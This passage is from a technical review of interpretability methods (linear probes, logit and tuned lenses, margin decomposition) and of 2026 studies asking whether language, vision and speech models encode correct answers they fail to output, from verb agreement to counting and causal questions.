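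Information alone can't be wrong, since the hidden state contains as much of it as the sentence does, whichever verb follows. *Use and usability* (2026) therefore places misrepresentation at a higher level, where the information has to be in a format that a system could use. If information counts as usable only when it can be decoded linearly, for instance, even the best linear decoder will make some mistakes, which may count as misrepresentations. The information must also be able to reach the parts of the system that would use it. A plural feature at "keys", for example, is not usable for verb agreement if no later layer can carry it to the verb slot.

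*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to Harding's first two criteria but rejects the misrepresentation criterion. Harding includes that criterion because representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. The paper argues that neither explains anything on its own, so a test for representation doesn't have to include misrepresentation.

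Whatever the right definition of representation, the diagnosis of agreement errors needs the third criterion. A feature-recognition failure in which the state encodes the wrong number is a misrepresentation, and the diagnosis assumes that the wrong verb follows from it. For BERT, there is evidence on all three points:

| Criterion | Evidence for number in BERT |
|---|---|
| Information | Linear probes read number at the subject and the verb slot |
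| Use | Erasing the right directions in the right layers harms agreement |
| Misrepresentation | Reversing number in layer 8 produces the wrong verb in 84.6% of sentences |

The researchers created the misrepresentation in the last row, so it shows that a wrong value would cause a wrong verb, but not that BERT's own errors arise this way. Correcting an LSTM's states just after the subject comes closer to showing how a network's own errors arise, because it started from the LSTM's natural states and prevented some of its errors.

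Researchers who claim that BERT represents number should also specify where. The evidence indicates that agreement depends on an encoding at the noun up to layer 8 and on another at the verb slot after layer 9. It doesn't show that BERT uses every encoding of number that a probe can read accurately in between. Most of the evidence comes from sentences that BERT normally gets right. BERT may choose the verb on some other basis in the sentences it gets wrong, so researchers also have to intervene on those.

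## When the number is encoded and the verb is still wrong

A rule-application failure can happen in two ways. The subject's number may have no effect on the choice of verb, even though a probe can detect it. Or it may push the model towards the right form, but a stronger preference for the other form, often the more common one, outweighs it. A probe for the subject's number gives the same result in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers need the model's scores for the two verb forms, which show how much the subject's number shifts the model's preference, even when the model still chooses the wrong form.

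### Ignored or outweighed

A feature can be easy to decode and have almost no effect on an answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to three vision-language models and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere?" Linear probes on the hidden states identified nearly every attribute of the scene, including the colours of objects the question didn't mention. The scores of "yes" and "no" mainly reflected things that change the answer, such as noise added to the picture. The models were right to ignore the other objects, but a model that encoded the subject's number and ignored it when choosing a verb would be making the first kind of error.

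For agreement, the two kinds of failure look different in the output arithmetic. A word's score is h·W[word], where W[word] is the output-head vector written u earlier. If the subject is singular and the choice is between "combats" and "combat", the margin in favour of the correct form is

M = h·(W[combats] − W[combat])

and the correct form is e^M times as probable as the wrong one. Now let h̄ be the average final state over many sentences, half with singular subjects and half with plural ones, and let Δh be the difference between this sentence's state and the average. The margin then splits into two parts:

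M = h̄·(W[combats] − W[combat]) + Δh·(W[combats] − W[combat])

The model's preference can be split into a baseline part, which is its preference in an average sentence, and a context part, which the particular sentence contributes. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) uses the same split to study factual errors.

Suppose the context favours "combats" by 1.5, and "combat" is ten times as common in the training text. If the baseline follows word frequency exactly, it favours "combat" by ln 10 ≈ 2.3. The margin is 1.5 − 2.3 = −0.8, so "combat" is about 2.2 times as probable and the model makes an error. Yet the model has encoded the number, and that has moved the scores in the direction the rule requires. With the same context, the model would have favoured "combats" if "combat" had been less than e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 times as common.

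Running the same sentence with a plural subject separates this model from one that ignores the number:

| | Margin for "combats", singular subject | Margin for "combats", plural subject |
|---|---|---|
| Number ignored | −2.3 | −2.3 |
| Number outweighed | 1.5 − 2.3 = −0.8 | −1.5 − 2.3 = −3.8 |

Both models choose "combat" every time, so their error rates are identical. But in the second model the margin is 3 points higher after a singular subject. Subtracting the pair's average margin leaves +1.5 and −1.5, and the sign now matches the subject. (BERT's lopsided verbs, taken as a group, resemble this case.)

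The average has to come from a set with equal numbers of singular and plural subjects. If 68% of the subjects were singular, as in the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues, the average context part would be 0.54 instead of 0, and the baseline would appear to be about −1.8. An intervention on the hidden states is still needed to show that the number acts through the encoding the probe reads.

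### Priors in a system that follows rules

It is debatable whether a model in the second row has broken the rule at all. Pavlick, in *Implementing Symbols and Rules with Neural Networks*, points out that a symbolic system can be probabilistic, and that priors can then outweigh evidence. Bayes' rule has the same form as the margin:

ln [P(combats | context) / P(combat | context)] = ln [P(context | combats) / P(context | combat)] + ln [P(combats) / P(combat)]

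The first term on the right is the evidence and the second is the prior. A symbolic system with evidence of 4.5 to 1 for "combats" and a prior of 10 to 1 against it would also choose "combat". Pavlick, who co-wrote the BERT frequency study, gives this explanation for BERT's errors on verb pairs in which one form is much more frequent than the other.

The argument shows that a system with symbols and rules can make such an error, but it doesn't explain why the evidence is so weak. Agreement is nearly obligatory in standard English, so a system that encoded the subject as singular with certainty and applied the rule as mandatory would give P(context | combat) a value near zero, too low for a tenfold prior to outweigh.

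A context part of 1.5 therefore has at least two explanations. The model may apply the rule strictly but assign only about 82% probability to the subject being singular, since ln(0.82/0.18) ≈ 1.5. Or it may assign that a probability near 1 but treat agreement as a tendency. The first explanation is closer to a feature-recognition failure. A probe's accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, but its probabilities might if they reflect the model's own uncertainty.

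### Where the preference for common words comes from

In BERT and GPT-2, part of the baseline comes from the output step. Just before the model scores the words, a normalisation step rescales the hidden state and adds a fixed vector b. This adds a constant, b·W[word], to each word's score, whatever the context. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) reports that in GPT-2 Small this constant correlates closely with the word's frequency in the training text (Spearman's ρ = 0.78).

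Removing b made rare words more probable and common words less probable. KL divergence measures how far each model's average predictions were from the word frequencies in its training text, and is zero when the two match. Without b, it rose from 0.20 to 0.39 in BERT-base and from 0.14 to 0.83 in GPT-2 Small, but only from 0.14 to 0.17 in GPT-2 XL. The largest models evidently get most of their preference for common words from somewhere else. BERT also has a separate constant for each word, but removing those had little effect.

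BERT-base's hidden states are almost orthogonal to b before the model adds it, so this part of the frequency preference is largely absent from the states a probe would normally read. The output step could therefore make the model prefer "combat" even when a number probe is right and the hidden state contains no error. However, Kobayashi and colleagues averaged over all words and didn't test pairs of verb forms, so the size of the effect on agreement is unknown.

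Removing b is not a good repair either. It raised GPT-2 Small's perplexity on human-written text from 19.4 to 65.9, though GPT-2 XL's rose only from 11.4 to 12.1. Reducing b too far also made the generated text less grammatical, especially in the small models.

### Reading intermediate layers through the output head

To find out where the wrong form gets ahead, researchers can apply the output head to an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. This is the logit lens:

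p_ℓ = softmax(W·norm(h_ℓ))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation. The hidden state is a running total, so applying the lens at a given layer amounts to setting the later layers' additions to zero. If "are" scores higher than "is" at layer 8 and lower at layer 12, something in between has probably reversed the preference. The lens needs no training, so unlike a probe, it can't memorise which nouns are plural.

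A poor lens score in a middle layer may only mean that the layer stores the feature in a different format from the one the output head uses. For example, layer 6 might encode a plural subject as (0, 2) and a singular one as (0, −2), while the output head compares "are" with "is" using only the first number. The lens would then give the two verbs equal scores, although a probe could separate the states perfectly. If layer 7 copies the second number into the first, the final states are (2, 2) and (−2, −2), and the model gets every verb right.

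*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes a real model that was writing about a boot hitting a ball while avoiding the word "ball". At layer 42, the logit lens produced fragments of punctuation with probabilities of about 0.001. From the same hidden state, a newer method, the Jacobian lens, assigned a probability of 0.54 to the sport the model was not naming.

The logit lens can also systematically favour certain words. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the lens's average predictions differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final predictions of the 160-million- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Pythia differ by only 0.0068 bits. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top word was often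 the input word. A lens that favours "is" would show agreement errors after plural subjects even in layers where nothing has gone wrong.

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a remedy. It first translates each layer's state into the format of the last layer, using a matrix A and a constant vector c that it learns for that layer:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + c_ℓ)

A tuned lens is trained to match the model's own final predictions as closely as possible. The training uses no labels for number, so it gives the lens no reason to pick up more grammar than the model uses. But when the model makes an error, the prediction the lens is trained to match is wrong. A tuned lens might show "is" at layer 6 because it has been trained to anticipate the model's final output, even though layer 6 encodes a plural subject. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that the tuned lens shows what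 the model is likely to predict and can hide the intermediate steps.

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, is meant to avoid this by using the effect that a small change in the state at layer ℓ has on the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that the logit lens is the special case in which the later layers pass the state on unchanged. The real effect varies with the prompt and position, so the Jacobian lens's single matrix per layer can only approximate it.

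With any of these methods, an early-layer lead for the more common verb form is weak evidence of a fault. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to Pythia-6.9B and found that the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens in more than 75% of cases at the first layer, but in only 33% of cases in the final output. Later layers replaced almost 80% of the early predictions. The model seems to start near baseline token frequencies and add context in later layers, so the common form should normally lead at first. An early lead is informative if it lasts longer in the errors than in matched successes.

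### Facts that models can decode but do not give

Ruscio and Thompson tested how often models represent the right answer internally when they give a wrong one. They asked eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 500 factual questions each, such as where a person was born, and looked only at the first token of each answer. They counted a question as a failure if another token containing a letter or digit scored higher than the first token of the correct answer. Each model failed on 358 to 426 questions.

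They then checked whether the correct answer was readable in the layers between 40% and 90% of the model's depth. A question about a birthplace may raise the scores of all cities, not just the correct one, so they compared each correct answer with up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same type. They counted the answer as readable only if its highest score in these layers beat the highest score of every decoy.

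The hidden states were read with the logit lens, a form of tuned lens, and a trained probe that scores how well a hidden state matches a candidate answer. As a control, the same probe was trained with a randomly chosen candidate marked as correct.

| Reader | Failures with a readable correct answer |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23–42% |
| Tuned lens | 33–43% |
| Trained probe | 27–31% |
| All three of these | 10–16% |
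| Probe trained on random labels | 10–15% |

With eight decoys, guessing would find the correct answer one time in nine, or 11%, so the randomized probe performs about as expected. If the trained probe finds the correct answer whenever it is there and otherwise does no better than the randomized probe, then only 16% to 23% of the failures contain a decodable correct answer, depending on the model.

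The logit lens and the tuned lens also disagree about individual questions. Of the failures that counted as readable under at least one lens, only 36% to 59% counted as readable under both. The overall rate is therefore more reliable than the diagnosis of any one error.

The readable evidence does push the models towards the correct answer. Ruscio and Thompson removed the direction along which the logit lens reads the answer, at the layer where it reads it most strongly. This lowered the answer's final margin by 1.4 to 3.5 points, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 0.1. The bookkeeping for these eight models may have mismatched some repeated questions, but five Qwen3 models without this problem showed similar drops of 1.6 to 3.8 points. The result is more consistent with the evidence being outweighed than with it being ignored. Some of this effect is expected anyway,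 because whatever the lens reads in a middle layer stays in the running total unless a later layer cancels it.

Next, the researchers strengthened the correct answer directly in the final state:

h_new = h + (T − a·h)a

Here a is the answer's output vector scaled to length 1, and T is the median value of a·h among the model's correct answers. This edit made the correct token the model's top prediction in 83% to 92% of failures. A random change of the same size did so in at most 0.6%, and setting the strongest wrong answer to a typical level did so in 3% to 8%. Among the Qwen3 models, the edit repaired 47% of failures in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 85% in the 14-billion-parameter model.

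The edit supplies the answer, so these high figures don't show that the models had already encoded it. The repair rate was 7 to 16 points lower for failures where the logit lens could read the answer than for unreadable failures that started with a similar margin, although the difference was statistically clear in only five of the eight models. Ruscio and Thompson likewise conclude only that enough support at the output is sufficient to produce the answer. For agreement, the same edit would add the direction of "are" to the final state and produce "are" as readily after "The key" as after "The keys". Changing the subject's number in an earlier layer, as Hao and Linzen did, is a better test of how the model selects the verb.

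The split into baseline and context is weaker evidence that word frequency causes the failures than it first seems. The competitor in each case was the highest-scoring wrong word, and choosing it that way favours words with a high baseline. The average state already favoured the wrong answer in 67% to 82% of failures, and the baseline scores correlated with log word frequency at about 0.5 to 0.57.

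Removing the frequency direction from the final state tests the explanation more directly. This restored the correct answer in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% for a random direction. In the Qwen3 models, it did no better than removing a random direction. So the main problem for factual questions seems to be too little support from the context, although removing one direction may leave some of the frequency preference in place.

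The same may not be true of verbs. An answer to a factual question has to score higher than every other word in the vocabulary, while "combats" only has to score higher than "combat" in a minimal-pair test. In the worked example, removing the baseline of 2.3 would correct the verb. Repeating the experiment on lopsided verb pairs would show whether real models behave this way.

For some questions, Ruscio and Thompson also narrowed down where the support is lost. They found 18 to 45 cases per model in which the model answered a question correctly in one format but not in another. They copied the last token's hidden state, at the input to the last quarter of the layers, from the successful run into the failing one. This restored the correct first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the state came from a different question. The late layers and output head could therefore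 produce the answer when given the right state, which suggests that the failure began earlier in most of these cases.

An earlier version of the study contained an error that could affect any analysis of margins. The software returned final states that it had already normalised, and the researchers' code normalised them again. Scores computed from these states had the same top word as the model's own scores in only 16% to 88% of test cases, compared with 96% to 100% after the correction. Qwen2.5-3B was the worst affected. In the earlier version, strengthening the answer almost never worked for this model. The corrected success rate is 90.7%, although the prompts had changed too. Before splitting a margin, researchers should check that h·W reproduces the model's own scores.

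### Who leaves when John promises Mary to leave

In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is to leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John is. Linguists call the first object control and the second subject control, after the noun that names who performs the second verb. A model that always picks the nearest noun gets "told" right and "promised" wrong.

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, used such sentences to compare a model's answers, its output head and a probe on the same items. They wrote 48 sentences, 16 each in English, Chinese and German, half with each kind of control. For each of seven models, they measured

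1. behaviour, by asking who leaves and comparing the probabilities of the two names, and by having the model choose between two paraphrases;
2. output-head readout, by applying the output head to the hidden states of each layer and comparing the scores of the two names;
3. probe accuracy, by training a linear probe on the states of the two names and the second verb, alone or in combination, and testing it on a sentence left out of the training set.

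The behaviour figure is the average of the two question formats, and the other two are the best results from any layer. The last two columns below come from a further test on subject control, in which Lu and colleagues left out either single sentences or every sentence with a given main verb.

| Model | Behaviour | Output head | Probe | Subject control, new sentences | Subject control, new verbs |
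|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Base | 59.4% | 70.8% | 93.8% | 91.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 51.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% | 90.3% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 79.2% | 79.2% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B Base | 57.3% | 68.8% | 81.2% | 91.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 51.0% | 58.3% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 8.3% |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 56.2% | 60.4% | 60.4% | 61.1% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4 E4B Instruct | 46.9% | 58.3% | 66.7% | 75.0% | 30.6% |

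In every model, the probe was at least as accurate as the output head, which was at least as accurate as the model's answers. The largest model, Qwen3-14B Instruct, chose the right paraphrase for 95.8% of object-control sentences but only 58.3% of subject-control sentences, even though the probe identified the right noun in all of the subject-control sentences. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model encodes who leaves but tends to choose the nearest noun when it answers.

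The 58.3% is 14 of 24 sentences, so its 95% confidence interval is about 39% to 76%. The scoring also partly determines the order of the three measurements, because it compares the best of many probes with an average of two formats. With 48 items, the best of a hundred probes performing at chance would score about 68%, as the calculation for selection over layers showed. The 14B model's 100% is far above that, but three of the seven probe scores are below it, so they are hardly evidence that those models encode the feature.

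The gap in the 14B model depends heavily on how the question is asked. To rule out a bias towards one option position, Lu and colleagues also tested forced choices with the options in both orders and averaged the results. This removed most of the gap in the 14B model, which scored 93.8% on subject control, or 95.8% when it chose between labels. With a third scoring method, it scored 50.0%. In the 0.6B instruct model, accuracy stayed low, at 50.0% and 56.2% over both kinds of control. The 14B model can evidently use what it encodes about "promise", but in some formats something else outweighs it.

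For the six smaller models, the probe results are in doubt. When the test sentences contained verbs missing from the training set, accuracy on subject control fell to 50% or less, so these probes had depended on particular verbs. Scores as low as 8.3% suggest that they also defaulted to one label. Leaving out a subject-control verb makes object control more common in the training set, so a probe that wasn't trained on the verb will tend to predict "object". That would also explain why the probes passed the same test on object control in every model.

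The 14B model's probe passed the test with new verbs, reaching 97.2%. It must have detected a property that verbs like "promise" share, even across languages. But in these sentences the verb type always determines the correct noun, so a probe can succeed by detecting a "promise"-type verb even if the model doesn't encode John as the one who leaves. This resembles the difference between encoding "keys" as plural and encoding it as the subject. Passive sentences such as "Mary was told by John to leave" could distinguish detecting the verb type from identifying who leaves, because the verb is still of the "tell" type but the person who leaves now comes first.

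The output-head figures are weaker evidence than they appear to be in the table. In the 14B model, the best layer did no better than the model's answers. In the other models, a low figure may reflect a mismatch between the layer's format and the output head's, and Lu and colleagues accept that a low figure alone is not evidence of a failure. They note that Gemma-4 E4B's design makes its middle layers the most likely to share the output head's format, and that this model also has the smallest gap between probe and behaviour. This is consistent with format explaining the gap in the other models, but Gemma's probe scored only 60.4%, so there was little encoded information to lose.

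Lu and colleagues also shifted the hidden states of Qwen3-0.6B Instruct along the probe's direction. This corrected none of the 18 subject-control questions the model had got wrong, at any strength they tried. The model may encode who leaves without using that information, or the probe's direction may never have represented who leaves, since the probe for this model had failed on new verbs.

Copying whole hidden states from other sentences did have an effect. In two base models, it helped most at or near the layer where the probe was most accurate. In two instruction-tuned models, it helped most ten layers after that (layer 26 instead of 16 in one, 27 instead of 17 in the other). Lu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning delays when the information takes a form the output head can use. If so, a feature could be perfectly decodable in the middle of the network without affecting the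 answer, because the later conversion fails. Four models and a few dozen sentences are too few to establish this, and the pattern could also arise if the probe and the copied states carry different information.

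## The same diagnosis for counting, variable tracking and causal questions

In 2026, several groups compared probes with answers on tasks outside grammar. Four of the five studies below conclude that the model has the right information but fails to express it. The fifth, on emotion in speech, found that much of what a probe can read has little effect on the answer. Each task has a feature that the model must recognise and a rule that turns it into an answer:

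| Task | Feature | Rule | Where the probe reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting | How often a letter occurs in a word | Give that number | End of the word and end of the prompt |
| Variable tracking | The value assigned to a key | Repeat that value | End of the prompt, last layer |
| Causal direction | Which event in a story causes the other | Answer "Yes" or "No" accordingly | End of the prompt, several layers |
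| Repeated actions in video | Number of repetitions in a clip | Give that number | End of the prompt, last layer |
| Speech emotion | The speaker's emotion | Choose the matching option | First answer position, last layer |

### Letter counting

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve open models from 2024, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 base models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

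The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each letter and tested it on new words. At the last token of the word, average accuracy was above 80% in most layers of every model. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes on single tokens scored above 90% in the early layers, but probes at the end of the prompt, where the model must answer, stayed below 80%.

Datta and colleagues ran no control task because testing on new words rules out memorisation. The probe could still have used other cues, such as word length, since a word with three e's is usually longer than a word with none. The average is also hard to interpret because the number of possible counts varies by letter. For a rare letter like "q", the probe may only have had to tell zero from one.

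Even a perfect probe score on the hidden state at the word wouldn't show that the model had counted anything. The number of p's in "apple" is a property of the word, so a probe may be able to read it whichever letter the prompt is about. The hidden state would then contain the spelling, and the model would still have to select the right letter. Comparing the "p" probe's accuracy on prompts about "p" and prompts about "a" would show whether the count is easier to read when it is relevant to the answer.

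The drop in probe accuracy between the word and the end of the prompt suggests that the model loses part of the feature on the way. That loss probably can't explain most of the errors. If the probe at the end of the prompt is right on 75 of 100 prompts and the model on 33, the probe is right on at least 42 of the model's 67 errors, even if all 25 of the probe's own errors are among them. But the probes were tested partly on words without the letter, and the models only on words with it, so the real figure could be lower.

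Datta and colleagues report that a probe can decode the count whether or not the model answers correctly. But if a model almost always outputs "1", its correct answers are for words with one such letter and its errors are for words with two or three. Comparing probe results for correct and incorrect answers therefore also depends on how well the probe decodes each count.

Their evidence that late layers suppress the correct count is weaker than it looks. In about 100 prompts that the model got wrong, they used the logit lens to track the probability of the model's eventual answer minus that of the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention and feed-forward network added about 9 and 8 percentage points to this gap. By definition, the gap is positive after the last layer whenever the model answers wrongly, and it is close to zero in any layer where the lens gives both numbers almost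 no probability. It would therefore grow even if no component suppressed the correct count. Suppression would be better supported if the correct count scored well in one layer and worse in a later one.

Copying hidden states between prompts revealed no attention head that specialises in carrying the count. The effects were small and spread over many layers, so the answer position may receive an incomplete count. Letter-counting errors thus seem to come from both partial loss of the count and a strong default answer. The models' scores for each answer could show whether the default outweighs the count or the count has no effect. If the count has any effect, the score for "2" should rise relative to the score for "1" when the word contains the letter twice.

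### Variable tracking

The task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* assigns a value to one key, such as KEY1 = [apple], and later a different value to another, such as KEY2 = [banana]. The model must then return the value of KEY1. Filler text separates the parts and repeats the competing value twelve times. In a harder version, the prompt gives one key three values in turn, and the model must return the first.

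The researchers distinguish errors in which the model picks the wrong value from errors in which it produces something that isn't a value at all. They scored the probe only on the first type. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B:

| Version | Filler tokens | Model accuracy | Probe accuracy on wrong-value errors | Errors with the right value encoded, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 73.9% | 73% |
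| Two keys | 512 | 0% | 39.0% | 38% |
| One key, three values | 256 | 6.9% | 35.4% | 34% |
| One key, three values | 512 | 0% | 12.4% | 11% |

The last column corrects for probe error, assuming the probe guesses correctly 2% of the time when the value is missing and is always right otherwise. A less accurate probe would raise these minimums. In the easiest setting, the last layer contains the right value for most errors, but in the hardest it may lack the value for nearly nine in ten.

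The main text describes training the probe on the errors, but the appendix describes training it on half of all trials and scoring it on the errors in the other half. This discrepancy makes little difference with 512 filler tokens, because nearly every trial was a wrong-value error.

Ruling out the model's answer barely helps a probe trained on errors here, because there are about 50 candidate values instead of two verb forms. A linear probe also can't succeed by predicting the value with the second-strongest trace. Suppose the state held a strong trace of "banana", a weaker trace of "apple" and nothing about which key had which value. A probe that favoured strong traces would predict "banana", and one that favoured weak traces would predict a word that never occurred. A score of 73.9% therefore suggests that the state marks "apple" as the value of KEY1, provided that the prompts pair the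 values at random.

But a probe trained on errors may also learn a format that occurs only in errors, and the probe's success then wouldn't show that the model could have used the value in that form. Training the probe on the model's correct answers and testing it on the errors would address this, but at 512 tokens the model has no correct answers to train on.

The study reports no control with shuffled labels, but a probe on the starting vectors partly makes up for this. Every prompt ends in the same opening bracket, so these vectors contain no information about the answer, and the probe scored 1.9%, about chance. Halfway through the network, accuracy was still only 8.3%. The sample is fairly small. If half the trials served as the test set, the 73.9% is based on about 200 errors, with a margin of about 6 points either way.

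The researchers also copied the output of single components from successful runs into failing ones. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, copying the attention output of layer 33 restored 18% of the lost margin between the right value and its competitor. In the failing runs, attention evidently brought less of the right value to the answer position, or more of the wrong one. Copying the output of the last feed-forward network reduced the margin by 3.3 points, and the researchers conclude that late feed-forward networks corrupt the answer. But this result means that the network's output reduced the margin more in the successful runs than in the failing ones, so that output can't explain the failures.

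Repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 0 to 399 out of 400 at a distance of 1,024 tokens. This repetition would help whether the original value had faded or a more recent one had outweighed it. The researchers designed controls that repeat an irrelevant or wrong assignment, but reported results only for the correct one.

### Causal direction

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) used stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. On 80 such items, nine chat models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters answered 35.0% to 52.5% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. A linear probe trained on ordinary stories scored at least 96.9% for every model.

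Ding and Zhang require more than accuracy before they say that a state encodes the answer. On the same run of the model, they ask that

1. the probe gives the answer that the story supports;
2. the probe gives the opposite answer on a counterfactual minimal pair, a nearly identical prompt for which the correct answer is reversed;
3. random directions, and sham directions fitted in the same way to stories with invented words, do no better than chance.

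Suppose a probe has learned that questions about smoking usually have the answer "Yes". It could score well on single questions if that is true of the test set, but it would give the same answer to both members of a minimal pair and get one wrong. The second condition therefore excludes every cue that stays the same within a pair, including the topic and the length of the story. The third condition is needed because a hidden state has thousands of dimensions, and some will separate a small set of examples by accident.

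Testing a probe on paired questions can't rule out a cue that changes along with the answer. Here, one question in each pair asked whether A causes B and the other whether B causes A, so a probe could pass by detecting which event the question mentions first. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that question format is partly confounded with the label. The probe apparently learned to tell forward questions from reversed ones, with 80 of each in the training set. But the researchers marked the models' answers against a yes-or-no key, in which 47.5% of the answers were "Yes". If the probe did learn to detect question order, its 97% and the models' 50% don't measure the same thing.

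Two other test results fit this explanation. A probe trained on one wording of the questions averaged 67.2% on four other wordings, and some combinations were at chance. Random directions reached 55% to 66%, slightly more than the third condition allows.

Ding and Zhang therefore base their claim about the probe on a more controlled set of stories, in which A causes B, merely occurs with B, or shares a cause with it. On this set, a probe on Qwen2.5-14B was right every time, but so was the model, so the cleanest evidence that the state encodes causal direction comes from questions the model already answers correctly. When the researchers left two of the six story types out of the probe's training data, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8.3%. The model still answered all of those questions correctly, so it can't have been relying on what that probe read.

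The interventions don't show whether the model uses the direction. In the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, removing the main directions along which paired states differ reduced the difference between the model's predictions for the two prompts by 96%. Removing random directions had no such effect. But the last state determines the prediction, so removing most of the difference between two such states will tend to make the predictions alike, whatever that difference represents.

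In another experiment, Ding and Zhang took 42 questions that the model had got wrong and replaced the last layer's state with the state from an ordinary question it had answered correctly. This corrected 24 of the answers, compared with 13 when the states came from randomly chosen questions. The output head receives only the copied state, so the model has to give the other question's answer. The 24 successes are therefore the cases in which both questions had the same correct answer.

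Changing the answer format gave better evidence. Qwen2.5-7B scored 26.3% on the ordinary question and 98.8% when it had to choose between "A → B" and "B → A". The correct option always came first, but a general preference for the first option can't explain the high score, because the model scored only about 38% on a similar test that listed "Yes" and "No", again with the correct option first. The model can apparently use the direction in one format but not in another, as the largest model did with "promise".

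### Repeated actions in video

Video models often miscount how many times an action repeats. For *RepProbe* (2026), Khoshnoodi and Bargal cut exercise videos into clips with exactly 1 to 20 repetitions. They also generated four-second synthetic clips in which one thing changes periodically, such as a flashing disc. They probed two 8-billion-parameter models, using 1,000 labelled clips for training and keeping other clips from the training videos out of the test set.

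| Clips | Model | Average error of the answer | Average error of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Cosmos-Reason2 | 3.91 | 2.49 |
| Exercise | Qwen3-VL | 7.88 | 3.05 |
| Synthetic | Cosmos-Reason2 | 7.75 | 0.62 |
| Synthetic | Qwen3-VL | 7.77 | 0.59 |

A probe trained on shuffled labels had an average error of 6.57, close to the 6.65 expected from random guessing. Always answering "10" would have a lower error, 5.0. The probe learns from its training labels that the counts run from 1 to 20, but the model isn't given this range. For Qwen3-VL on exercise clips, the probe's error is 4.83 points lower than that of the model's own answers, and the range alone could account for 2.88 of those points.

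Khoshnoodi and Bargal argue that the probe has no more capacity than the output head, since both apply a linear map to the same vector. Any count the probe finds is therefore available to the head, so the fault must lie in the output.

The probe and the output head do have equal capacity, which answers a common objection that probes do computations the model can't do. But they are trained differently. The researchers fitted the probe's weights to 20 labels on this one task, while the output head has a single set of weights for the whole vocabulary and also has to predict dates, prices and names. Its vector for "twelve" can't change to suit a video of push-ups. The earlier layers have to encode the count in directions the head already uses, and if they don't, the failure is due as much to them as to the head. If linear decodability were enough to show an output failure, any wrong answer would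 count as one whenever the relevant feature was decodable, even if the model never used that feature.

The probe may also be doing some of the counting itself. After the first of the language model's 36 layers, the probe's error on exercise clips was already 2.91 for Cosmos-Reason2 and 4.09 for Qwen3-VL. The model has done little processing by then, so the probe probably combines visual cues that correlate with higher counts. Clip length is one such cue, but it doesn't fully explain the probe's accuracy. For Cosmos-Reason2, predicting the count from length alone gave an average error of 0.57 relative to the true count, compared with 0.30 for the probe.

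Synthetic clips remove the cue of length, but the models received only 16 frames of each clip. In clips with 14 to 20 repetitions, that is about one frame per repetition, too few to show the individual cycles. The probe was still within one of the true count in more than 90% of these clips. The probe may have learned the pattern that each count leaves in the sampled frames, which would give the right number even if the model never counted.

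When Khoshnoodi and Bargal compared the scores of the words "one" to "twenty", Qwen3-VL favoured "fifteen" and Cosmos-Reason2 favoured "eighteen" across the whole range of counts. Numbers whose words are more common in text tended to appear more often in the models' answers (r = 0.41), but with only 20 numbers this correlation isn't significant at the 5% level. Khoshnoodi and Bargal didn't change the hidden states, so it remains unknown whether the answers depend on anything the probe detects.

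### Speech emotion

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, tested directly how much of such a gap lies in the output. They asked five speech models whether a speaker sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral, using two collections of acted recordings. Alongside the usual probe on the last hidden state, they trained a reader that received only the differences between the model's scores for the four options. The gap between probe and answer then has two parts:

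A_state − A_answer = (A_scores − A_answer) + (A_state − A_scores)

Each A is an accuracy, which for the two trained readers is measured on new speakers. The first part is the accuracy the model could gain from a better choice among the scores it already computes. The second part is the additional accuracy from reading the whole state.

| Model and recordings | Answer | Reader on the option scores | Probe on the full state |
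|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3, CREMA-D | 90.6% | 94.3% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio, CREMA-D | 70.3% | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| Phi-4-MM, CREMA-D | 27.9% | 35.4% | 72.2% |
| Average of all ten combinations | 47.4% | 57.1% | 75.2% |

On average, the step from state to scores accounts for 18.1 points of the 27.8-point gap, and the choice among the scores accounts for the other 9.7. The 18.1 figure may be too high, because the probe on the state has thousands of inputs and the reader on the scores has only three.

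A simple correction recovers some of the first part. If p̂_k is the average probability that the model gives option k over many recordings, Peng and Nuchged add

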